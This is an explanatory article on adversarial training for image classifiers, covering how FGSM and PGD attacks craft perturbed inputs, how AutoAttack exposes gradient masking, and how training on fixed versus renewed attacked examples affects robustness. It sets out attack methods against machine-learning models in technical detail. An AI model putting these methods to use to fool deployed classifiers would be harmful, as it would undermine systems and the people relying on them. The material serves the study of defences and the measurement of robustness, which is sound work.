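# Adversarial training by adding adversarial examples to clean data, compared with stronger training procedures

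## Adversarial examples and the attacks used to make them

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to resist inputs that someone has altered to make it fail. In the simplest version, a developer uses an attack to alter some of the training inputs, gives them their correct labels, and trains the model on altered and unaltered inputs together. A stronger version, PGD adversarial training, uses projected gradient descent (PGD) at every training step to search for an input nearly as damaging as the worst one an attacker could pick. Much of the research behind both versions concerns image classifiers, and the basic ideas are easiest to see with images.

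### Basic terms

A classifier gives an input a score for each possible class and predicts the class with the highest score. An image input x is a list of numbers, one per pixel (three per pixel in colour), usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers θ, to lower the loss L(θ, x, y), which measures how badly the model does on input x when the correct label is y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is near zero when that probability is near 1 and grows as the probability falls. An attack keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise the loss.

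An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong although its correct label has not changed. The changes allowed by those limits form the perturbation set. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark for image classifiers, counts a change δ to an image x with correct label y as successful if δ belongs to the perturbation set and the model's highest-scoring class for x + δ is not y. The most common set, called an ℓ∞ ball, lets the attacker change every pixel at once, but none by more than ε, the attacker's budget. RobustBench uses ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Ordinary image files store brightness in levels from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight levels in either direction,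 and some papers write it as ε = 8. Another set, the ℓ2 ball, limits the overall length of the change but lets single pixels change more.

The condition that a perturbation must not change an image's true label is easy to violate. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) mentions an earlier paper that claimed 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle, so no classifier could truly reach 70% accuracy at that ε.

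The term "adversarial example" is slightly ambiguous because attacks sometimes fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) calls an attack's output a "candidate" adversarial image until the model misclassifies it. Adversarial training generally uses the candidates whether or not they fool the model. "Attacked input" is a convenient name for both successful and unsuccessful candidates.

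Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can compute its gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a tiny change in each pixel. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the input on a different model and tries it on the target. This often works because even models with different designs and training data tend to misclassify the same altered inputs.

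### Why small changes add up

It seems odd that a change too small to notice could flip a prediction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to simple addition. Take a model that tells sevens from threes by a weighted sum of pixels, s = w·x + b, and predicts "seven" when s is positive. To push the score down, the attacker moves each pixel by ε against the sign of its weight. Every pixel then contributes a drop of ε times the size of its weight, and all the drops point the same way. With n pixels and an average absolute weight m, the total shift is

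ε · m · n.

A handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels has n = 784. With m = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the shift is 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. If the model turns scores into probabilities with the logistic function, a score of 2 means 88% confidence in "seven". The attack lowers the score to −1.92 and the confidence to 13%, though it changes no pixel by more than a tenth of its range. A real attack shifts the score somewhat less, because a fully black pixel cannot get any blacker. The total shift grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on the change to each pixel stays fixed.

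Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight in the example has size 0.05 and each pixel moves up or down at random by 0.1, the typical shift is about 0.14, one twenty-eighth of the shift the attacker produces. According to lecture notes from MIT, random noise also rarely fools neural networks, while a perturbation in a calculated direction does.

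Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to separate threes from sevens. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on images attacked at ε = 0.25. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to be vulnerable too, partly because their designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. For example, a network built from the popular ReLU unit, which passes positive values through and sets negative ones to zero, is piecewise linear. When they attacked a neural network trained on handwritten digits, again at ε = 0.25, it misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

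Linearity may not fully explain adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, say that the field has no consensus on the mechanism. They propose superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and a small change to one disturbs others. They support this with theory, toy models and one standard image network, ResNet18, in which adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. The two explanations are compatible, and the simplest attack is still based on the linear one.

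### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the linear argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The attacker computes the loss L on the clean image with its correct label. One backward pass gives the gradient ∇ₓL, which holds one number per pixel. The number is positive if brightening that pixel would raise the loss and negative if darkening it would. The attacker takes only the sign of each number, ignoring its size, and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction.

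Discarding the sizes of the gradients is the right choice under this budget. If the loss is linear near x, a change δ raises it by the sum of each pixel's gradient times that pixel's change. Each term is largest when the pixel moves as far as the budget permits in the direction of its gradient, however small the gradient is. So for a linear score, no other attack within the budget does better than FGSM.

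FGSM can overshoot when the loss is curved. Suppose that changing one pixel by d brightness levels changes the loss by 4d − d²/2, with a budget of 8 levels. The slope at d = 0 is positive, so FGSM jumps to d = 8, where the change in loss is 32 − 32 = 0. An attack that takes steps of 2 and checks the slope after each would stop at d = 4, where the loss is 8 higher than at the start.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

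The PGD attack is that more careful attacker. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-loss attack and regularized attack*, puts it in the same family as FGSM, the attacks that look for the highest loss within a budget. Its update rule is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is a step size smaller than ε, and Π is the projection back into the perturbation set. A run goes like this:

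1. Start at a random point inside the budget, by adding to each pixel a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move each pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project: pull any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel whose clean value is 100 on the 0–255 scale can end anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 105, two upward steps take it to 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If changes elsewhere in the image have by then reversed the sign of this pixel's gradient, the next step lowers it to 106. FGSM cannot make this correction because it computes the gradient only once, at the clean image.

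Because PGD starts from a random point near the image, an attacker can run it several times from different starting points. A careful evaluation does this and counts the model as fooled on an image if any run succeeds. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a small study on images of clothing, uses typical settings of 20 steps of 0.25ε each, with three restarts.

How much do the extra steps buy? That depends on the budget. Mądry and colleagues note that for small ε the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM lands near what PGD finds. With larger budgets the gap can be wide. Kurakin and colleagues attacked a model trained normally on ImageNet, and FGSM produced errors on roughly 63% to 69% of images. A multi-step attack that pushed each image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability succeeded more than 99% of the time. (The two attacks also differ in their target,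 so the number of steps may not account for the whole gap.)

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst input either. The loss surface has many separate peaks, and a run can stop on a low one. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended far apart, but at very similar loss values. From this they conjectured that an attacker using only gradients will not do much better than PGD. This has held up fairly well as a rule of thumb, with exceptions that matter a lot for measuring robustness.

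### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is ideally the share it classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set, but computing this exactly is intractable for networks of useful size. Researchers instead report the share that the model still classifies correctly under a particular attack. Croce and colleagues stress that this figure is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack can lower it without any change to the model.

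The spread can be large. Mądry and colleagues tested a single CIFAR-10 model, trained with PGD, at a single budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Model used to build the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Copy trained on clean images only | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM | The model itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The model itself | 50.0% |
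| PGD, 20 steps | The model itself | 45.8% |

One experiment supports calling this model 86% robust and another supports 46%, so a robust accuracy is close to meaningless without the attack and budget used to measure it.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a standard test suite, AutoAttack, after finding two weak points in ordinary PGD. Its fixed step size can be badly chosen, and the cross-entropy loss can fail to provide a usable gradient. When a model gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the computed gradient rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are a misleading guide for attacks even though adversarial examples still exist nearby.

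AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier attacks failed to get misclassified, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss based on the gaps between class scores, which does not become flat when predictions are very confident. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The last, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so masking the gradient does not stop it.

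Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published models whose predictions involve no randomness. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in every case but one, and by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. The largest gap between attacks was for a model that kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD but 0.00% under the full suite. PGD-trained models did much better. For example, a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues dropped only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

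AutoAttack is still the default tool for testing robustness, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes, and its developers recommend it as a minimum test. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, can sometimes reduce accuracy further, and RobustBench accepts such results alongside the standard score. AutoAttack settings also vary between papers. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, drops FAB, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and tests a quarter of the images to save computation. As a guide to typical values, the CIFAR-10 models collected in *VanillaBench* (2026) have clean accuracies of 82–94% and AutoAttack accuracies of 27–64% at 8/255.

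*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors spot them almost perfectly, and that results on tiny images do not carry over well to larger ones. These are good reasons not to treat these scores as a measure of a deployed system's safety, but they matter less when comparing two training methods under the same test.

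### Three choices in training

In adversarial training, a developer chooses how strong an attack to use, whether to keep generating new adversarial examples, and how much clean data to include. The attack can range from a single FGSM step to many steps of PGD. The developer can generate the examples once and store them, or keep generating new ones against the current model. This choice matters because an adversarial example exploits the model as it was when the example was made. The proportion of clean data can range from nearly all to none.

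People often treat these choices as one because the best-known training procedures differ in several of them at once. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM, generated new examples throughout training and gave clean images half the weight. Mądry and colleagues used multi-step PGD, also generated new examples throughout, and trained only on attacked images to minimise the worst-case loss. If the second model is more robust, the cause may be the stronger attack, the lack of clean data, or both. The two can be chosen separately, as when Durgule trained with 20-step PGD and still gave clean images half the weight.

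## Adding attacked inputs to the training data, step by step

Ordinary training works through the data in small batches and adjusts the parameters θ slightly after each one to lower the loss. Simple adversarial training adds an attack to that loop. In its most common form, it goes like this:

1. Take a batch of clean inputs with their correct labels.
2. Attack some or all of them, keeping every change within the perturbation set.
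3. Give each attacked input the label of the clean input it came from.
4. Combine the attacked inputs with clean ones.
5. Adjust θ to lower the loss on the combined batch, and return to step 1.

Step 3 is a big part of the method's appeal because labelling new data usually takes human work. Here the developer can copy the existing labels, since the perturbation set should contain only changes that preserve the correct answer. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to active learning, in which an algorithm selects new inputs for a human to label, except that a copying rule replaces the human. If the budget is so large that an attack changes the true class of some images, their copied labels will be wrong and the model will learn from them.

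In step 4, the developer can either add the attacked copies to the batch or replace the originals with them. If the batch has 32 images and the developer attacks 16, adding the copies gives 48 images, 32 of them clean. Replacing the originals gives 32 images, 16 of them clean. Researchers have called both procedures adversarial training.

### Once, in rounds, or at every batch

The loop above attacks the current model at every batch, but a developer can also run the attack less often.

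The simplest option is to train a model, attack the training inputs once, add the results to the dataset and train some more. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, did a version of this with an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error. They took networks already trained on clean images and trained them for five more epochs (full passes through the training data) on one fixed set of attacked images, with no clean images included. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) also reports a single round of retraining, but recommends that developers ideally repeat the attack and retraining on each new network.

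*A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) turned those repeated rounds into an algorithm called RAD. It suits problems such as spam filtering, where only the people behind one class of input have a reason to evade the classifier. RAD trains a classifier, attacks every malicious example, adds any new attacked examples to the training set and trains again. It stops when the attack produces no new examples, which took between 5 and 20 rounds in the paper's experiments.

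RAD keeps every attacked example, so when it stops, the training set contains the strongest version of each malicious example that the attack can find against the final classifier. No example can contribute a negative loss, so the total training loss is at least as high as the classifier's loss under that attack. Lowering the training loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss under attack. Li and colleagues point out that this guarantee no longer holds if the developer removes or reweights attacked examples to restore the original balance between classes. It also fails if real attackers search better than the training attack does.

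Goodfellow and colleagues, by contrast, kept generating new adversarial examples against the current model throughout training. Kurakin and colleagues include this step in their definition of adversarial training.

### From an expensive attack to a cheap one

The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to Szegedy and colleagues, who drew attention to adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013 and trained networks on a mixture of clean and attacked examples. They kept a pool of attacked examples, mixed it into the original training data, and kept replacing a random part of the pool with newly generated examples. At any point, some of the pool had therefore been generated against slightly earlier versions of the model.

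Their training experiments mainly tested accuracy on clean data. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the result as mild regularisation, meaning that the attacked examples discouraged the network from fitting quirks of its training set. They add that nobody had shown this training to improve on dropout, a standard regularisation technique that switches off random units during training.

One obstacle was computing time. Szegedy and colleagues generated each example with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method that they had to run many times per image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later timed that attack on a small digit classifier, using a 2015 laptop. It took more than 4 seconds per image, while FGSM took 20 milliseconds. For a training set of 60,000 images, one pass would take nearly three days with the older attack and 20 minutes with FGSM. Training often takes dozens of passes,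 so a developer who wanted fresh examples throughout needed a fast method like FGSM.

### The mixed loss

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the mixture of clean and attacked data directly into the loss:

α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y).

The first term is the ordinary loss on a clean image, and the second is the loss on the same image after an FGSM attack. α sets the balance between them. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses α = 0.5 in all its experiments, without tuning, because the first guess worked well enough.

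An attacked image can influence training much more than the clean one, even when their losses have equal weights. In the earlier example of the sevens and threes, the attack cut the probability of the correct answer from 88% to 13%. The clean image then has a loss of 0.13 and the attacked one a loss of 2.06. The mixed loss is about 1.09, and 94% of it comes from the attacked image. Early in training, the updates therefore mostly fit the model to the attacked copies, and the balance shifts as the model learns to resist them.

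For a linear classifier, one can write out exactly what the attacked half of the loss does. Count the score as positive when it favours the correct class, and call this the margin. The worst attack lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the loss on an attacked input is

log(1 + exp(−(margin − ε‖w‖₁))).

In the same example, ε‖w‖₁ is the shift of 3.92. Training can lower this loss by widening the margins or by shrinking weights the classifier doesn't need.

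That looks a lot like L1 weight decay, an older technique that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, but the adversarial penalty can fade once the margins are wide enough, while weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. This difference mattered in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 gave good results on their digit networks, but a weight-decay coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong and left the network stuck with over 5% error on its training data.

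The training update also doesn't account for how changing θ changes the perturbation FGSM would choose. It treats the attacked image as fixed because FGSM depends on the gradient only through its sign, and the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues tried smoother attacks, such as adding a scaled gradient, which let the update account for this change. Training on these attacks regularised the model much less, perhaps because they were easier to resist.

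### Results on handwritten digits

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the mixed loss on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They used a maxout network, a type of neural network built from piecewise linear units. The mixed loss cut the network's error rate under FGSM at ε = 0.25 from 89.4% to 17.9%.

The error rate on clean test images also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, but that is a difference of ten images. A larger network gives better evidence. Its error rate was 1.14% with ordinary training and averaged 0.782% over five runs with adversarial training. For those five runs, Goodfellow and colleagues also changed the rule for when to stop training. They used the error on attacked validation images, which kept falling after the error on clean validation images had leveled off.

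Control experiments showed that the improvement came from the direction of the perturbation. Training with random changes of +ε or −ε to each pixel left the FGSM error rate at 86.2%, and training with random changes of varying size left it at 90.4%. This fits the linear explanation of adversarial examples.

The trained network still misclassified 17.9% of the FGSM images built on the network itself, with an average confidence of 81.4% in its wrong answers. FGSM images built on the ordinary network caused a slightly higher error rate on the trained one, 19.6%. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without it, so FGSM probably missed some of the trained network's weaknesses.

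### Scaling up to ImageNet

MNIST is small and easy, and it was unclear whether the method would work on large photographs in a thousand classes. Kurakin and colleagues tried it on ImageNet with Inception v3, a large image classifier, using 50 machines that each processed 32 images at a time.

In each batch of 32, they attacked 16 images and put the results in place of the originals. They then gave every attacked image a weight λ = 0.3 in the loss:

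(sum of clean losses + λ · sum of attacked losses) / (16 + 16λ).

The denominator is 20.8, and the attacked images contribute 4.8 of it. They therefore made up half of each batch but received only 23% of the weight, compared with 50% in Goodfellow and colleagues' loss. Kurakin and colleagues chose 16 attacked images per batch after comparing several proportions of clean images.

Mixing clean and attacked images in the same batch turned out to be important. Inception v3 uses batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network using their average and spread across the batch, so clean and attacked images in a mixed batch share the same averages. The first 10,000 training steps used only clean images, mostly so that many experiments could start from the same partly trained model. Waiting longer to add attacked images reduced accuracy on strongly attacked images by up to 4%.

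Like FGSM, their training attack takes one step of size ε, but it moves towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability rather than away from the correct class. They avoided FGSM because it uses the correct label, and a model can learn to infer that label from the perturbation.

They also stopped using a single ε, because a fixed value made the network robust only to perturbations of that size. They give no detailed explanation, but a likely one is that a one-step attack with a fixed ε moves nearly every pixel by exactly ε, so the model is never trained on smaller changes. They instead drew a separate ε for each image, between 0 and 16 brightness levels, from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 8. Small values were therefore more common than large ones, and about half were below 5.

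The table gives the share of images for which the model's top prediction was correct under the same type of one-step attack used in training. The deeper model is Inception v3 with two extra blocks of layers.

| Model | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Inception v3 | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
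| Deeper model | Ordinary | 78.7% | 33.5% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 31.6% |
| Deeper model | Adversarial | 78.1% | 75.4% | 75.7% | 75.6% | 74.4% |

At ε = 16, adversarial training raised Inception v3's accuracy under attack from 29.5% to 73.9% and lowered its accuracy on clean images by 0.8 percentage points. The deeper model lost a little less clean accuracy and was slightly more accurate under attack at every ε, though it had also started out more accurate.

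On MNIST, the same kind of training had improved clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that this is because adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which helps when a model overfits a small dataset. ImageNet models already make many errors on their training data, so extra regularisation can reduce their clean accuracy.

The resistance did extend to similar attacks. In a shorter comparison, a model trained on the least-likely-class attack had 72.2% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16, compared with 36.7% for an ordinary model. Training on a variant of FGSM that used the model's predicted label instead of the correct one raised accuracy only to 40.0%, and training on random noise did not help.

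In the table, the adversarially trained Inception v3 was more accurate under attack at ε = 8 than at ε = 2. Accuracy under a true worst-case attack can never rise as ε grows, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. The one-step attack was therefore clearly not finding the worst inputs at the larger budgets, and 73.9% overstates the model's robustness.

### Testing with the attack used for training

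These results established that a network can learn to resist the attack it trains on and some closely related ones, but not that it becomes harder to fool in general. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) criticised the field for conflating the two. They cited Goodfellow and colleagues as an example, because they had reported better accuracy under FGSM without testing more precise attacks.

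Their own experiment shows why this matters. They took LeNet, a small digit classifier, and searched for adversarial examples within 20 brightness levels using two methods. One was the older L-BFGS attack. The other was a new search that exploits the fact that a ReLU network is exactly linear in a small region around each image, so that a standard linear-programming solver can find the nearest error there. They then trained copies of the network on examples from each method, adding them to the clean data in two rounds. The percentages are the share of test images for which each search found an adversarial example:

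| Training examples | L-BFGS search | Linear-programming search |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Clean + L-BFGS | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Clean + linear programming | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Training on L-BFGS examples removed a quarter of the network's weaknesses as measured by L-BFGS, but almost none as measured by the stronger search. Training on examples from the stronger search helped under both tests, so its protection carried over to the weaker attack. The effects are small, and two searches on one digit network are a narrow basis for a general rule.

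FGSM was even less informative in this setting. Before adversarial training, it found an adversarial example against the ordinary network for just one of the 10,000 test images, while the linear-programming search found them for about 700 at the same budget. A researcher who tested only with FGSM would have concluded that the network was almost perfectly robust.

Kurakin and colleagues found that training on one-step adversarial examples gave their ImageNet model almost no protection against stronger, multi-step attacks.

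## Attack examples made once and attack examples renewed as the model changes

A model can resist the adversarial examples it was trained on and still be easy to fool, because the attack used to make them was weak or because the developer made them against an earlier version of the model. An attack pushes inputs across the decision boundary, which separates the inputs a model puts in one class from those it puts in another. Retraining on the attacked inputs moves the boundary, and the new boundary has weak points that the old examples don't cover. The same problem affects examples made against another fixed model and stored lists of attack prompts for a language model.

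### A worked example with two features

Two training points are enough to show this: (1, 0.5) with label +1, and its mirror image (−1, −0.5) with label −1. The classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts +1 if the result is positive, so its boundary is a straight line through the origin. Training picks the line farthest from its nearest training point. The attacker may move each coordinate by up to 0.9. Whenever an attacked copy of the positive point is added to the training set, its mirror image is added with label −1. This keeps the example symmetric, so we need to follow only the positive point.

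Training on the clean points gives weights (2, 1). The point (1, 0.5) then scores 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Both weights are positive, so the worst attack lowers both coordinates by 0.9, to (0.1, −0.4). The attacked point scores 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the classifier gets it wrong.

The developer adds (0.1, −0.4) with label +1 and retrains. The two positive points lie on a line with slope 1, and the boundary farthest from both points is parallel to that line. That gives weights (1, −1), under which each point scores 0.5. The stored attack no longer works, so a developer who tested only on the stored points would see perfect accuracy. But the second weight is now negative, so the attacker now raises the second coordinate instead of lowering it. The new attack moves (1, 0.5) to (0.1, 1.4), which scores −1.3.

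The retrained classifier is easier to fool than the original. An attack with budget ε can lower a linear score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The original classifier therefore fails once 3ε exceeds 2.5, at a budget of about 0.83, while the retrained one fails once 2ε exceeds 0.5, at a budget of 0.25.

Adding (0.1, 1.4) and retraining again gives weights (1, 0). The positive points nearest the boundary are now the two attacked ones, one directly above the other, so the best boundary is the vertical axis. The attacker can lower the first coordinate from 1 to 0.1 but cannot make it negative, so this classifier stays correct under every allowed change. It ignores the second coordinate, which predicts the label perfectly on clean data. A change of 0.9 can reverse that coordinate's sign, so a classifier that is robust at this budget can give it only a little weight.

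Two rounds are enough here because the example is linear and has only two coordinates. The worst attack on a linear classifier moves every coordinate by the full amount allowed, so there are only four candidates. A handwritten digit with 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ candidates, about 10²³⁶, and the worst input for a neural network may not be one of them.

### What repeated retraining guarantees

The example follows the same loop as RAD, Li and colleagues' retraining algorithm. Both start every attack from the original inputs, but RAD attacks only the malicious class.

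The loss that a defender would like to minimise is the adversarial risk,

R(θ) = Σ L(θ, x, y) over benign examples + Σ L(θ, A(θ, x), y) over malicious examples,

plus a penalty on large parameters. Here A(θ, x) is the version of x that an attacker would send against a classifier with parameters θ. Minimising R directly is hard because every change to θ also changes the attacked inputs. RAD instead minimises the ordinary training loss on its stored examples, which any learning algorithm can do, and once the loop stops, that loss is an upper bound on R.

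A set of attack examples made once has no such guarantee. After the first retraining in the two-feature example, the stored set contains (0.1, −0.4), but the current classifier's worst case is (0.1, 1.4). The classifier makes no errors on its training set but gets every point wrong under attack.

The guarantee applies only if the loop stops. It always stops if the number of possible inputs is finite, but the proof does not limit how long this takes. The attack must also return the same result every time it is given the same classifier and input. In the two-feature example, the final weights (1, 0) make (0.1, 0), (0.1, 1) and many other points equally bad, so an attack that picked among them at random could keep adding examples needlessly. Li and colleagues' attack avoids this problem because it leaves an input unchanged if it cannot make the input look benign.

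A more demanding assumption is that the attack finds the attacker's best option. Li and colleagues model an attacker who weighs looking benign against a penalty for changing the input. They can solve this problem exactly for a linear classifier with continuous features. For harder cases, they use a local search that changes one feature at a time and restarts from several random points. For this search they prove a weaker bound, which holds with high probability and adds an allowance for failed searches. With 1,000 malicious examples and a search that misses the best option 1% of the time, the allowance is about 19 errors at 95% confidence. In their experiments the failure rate fell quickly with more restarts, but the inputs had at most 2,000 features, and it is unclear how well this result carries over to large image networks.

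The bound can also be loose, because a spam email with 20 stored attacked versions counts 21 times in the training loss but only once in R. R covers only the training data, so a low value does not guarantee robustness on new emails. Still, on a spam-filtering task with 30 features, RAD nearly matched a slower method that minimises R directly. The slower method could not handle many more features.

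### Fine-tuning on one stored set

Neural networks can benefit somewhat from training on a fixed set of adversarial examples. In the DeepFool experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned networks on a stored set of adversarial images and compared two ways of generating them.

DeepFool approximates the decision boundary as flat near the image, moves the image to the nearest point on that approximation, and repeats until the prediction changes. This usually takes fewer than three steps, and the resulting change is close to the smallest one that causes an error. FGSM's changes were typically about five times as large as DeepFool's when ε was set to the smallest value that made the network misclassify 90% of images.

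The DeepFool experiments measured robustness as the average length of the smallest change that fools the network, relative to the length of the image (treating both as vectors). Fine-tuning on DeepFool images raised robustness by 50% for the MNIST networks and by about 40% for Network in Network, a CIFAR-10 model. Surprisingly, fine-tuning on FGSM images sometimes lowered robustness.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the FGSM changes were too large. On LeNet, an MNIST network, the average FGSM change had as large a norm as the image itself. Changes of that size can turn one digit into another, which makes the label copied from the original image wrong. To test this, they doubled and tripled the DeepFool changes before fine-tuning, and the networks became less robust.

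The FGSM sets also hurt accuracy on clean images. The table gives test error after fine-tuning on each type of image:

| Network | Clean images | DeepFool images | FGSM images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

The size of the changes probably doesn't fully explain this. Goodfellow and colleagues slightly improved clean accuracy on MNIST by training on FGSM images with ε = 0.25, and the FGSM changes for LeNet here were about the same size, 0.26. But Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean images half of the total weight and kept renewing the attacked images as the model changed, and this experiment did neither.

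Training on DeepFool images produced modest gains. For Network in Network, the smallest successful change grew by 40%, from 2.3% of the image's norm to about 3.2%. DeepFool was used for both training and testing, which probably makes the gain look larger than it is. No network was trained on renewed DeepFool examples, so we can't tell from this experiment how much robustness was lost by using a fixed set.

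The choice of test also affected the measured robustness when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned Network in Network on FGSM images with a lower learning rate. Testing with FGSM exaggerated the improvement and missed a loss of robustness after the first epoch that DeepFool detected.

### Building a "robust" dataset

These stored sets contained attacks on one particular model. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that it was at least partly possible to design a better dataset that would make any model robust through ordinary training.

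They distinguish robust features, which still predict the label after an attack, from non-robust features, which predict the label on clean data but can be reversed by a small change. In the two-feature example, the first coordinate is robust and the second is not. Ordinary training uses both kinds because both reduce errors. If a dataset contained only robust features, ordinary training would learn only those.

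Ilyas and colleagues tried to build such a dataset from CIFAR-10:

1. Train a network with PGD adversarial training.
2. For each training image x, record the activations of the network's last hidden layer, which summarise the features it uses.
3. Take another training image at random and adjust its pixels, over 1,000 steps, until it produces nearly the same activations as x.
4. Store the adjusted image with the label of x.

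The random starting image is unrelated to the label of x, so any features the robust network does not use should be useless for predicting the stored label.

They then trained new networks on the stored images in the ordinary way and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The budgets here limit the ℓ2 length of the change to each image, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Training | Clean | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
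|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original data | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial, original data | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The control dataset came from the same procedure, but with an ordinary network instead of the robust one. Training on it gave almost no robustness, so the benefit came from the robust network's features and not from the image processing.

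Even if these figures are right, the dataset kept only part of the original network's robustness. Some of the loss arose because the stored images look different from ordinary ones. At the 0.25 budget, in a variant that started from random noise, the new network had 62% robust accuracy on processed test images and 48% on ordinary ones. The dataset also cannot replace adversarial training, because building it requires an adversarially trained network. At best, it would let other models reuse the results of one computationally demanding training run.

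### Retests with stronger attacks

Ilyas and colleagues checked their result with up to 2,500 PGD steps and with a second loss function, and accuracy barely changed. But both attacks relied on gradients. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) repeated the construction in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* and tested the resulting networks with AutoAttack, which includes an attack that needs no gradients.

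They also tried a more direct way to build a robust dataset, using kernel regression, a type of model whose predictions can be calculated from the training data with a formula. The formula let them calculate how altering a training image would change the trained model's loss on attacked inputs. They repeatedly attacked the current model with PGD and adjusted the training images to lower this loss, then froze the images and trained ordinary neural networks on them.

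The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, first under 20-step PGD and then under AutoAttack:

| Network | Ilyas-style dataset | Optimised dataset | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 52.9% → 0.0% | 67.0% → 0.0% | 31.5% → 26.2% |
| AlexNet | 25.6% → 0.0% | 49.1% → 0.9% | 24.4% → 19.0% |
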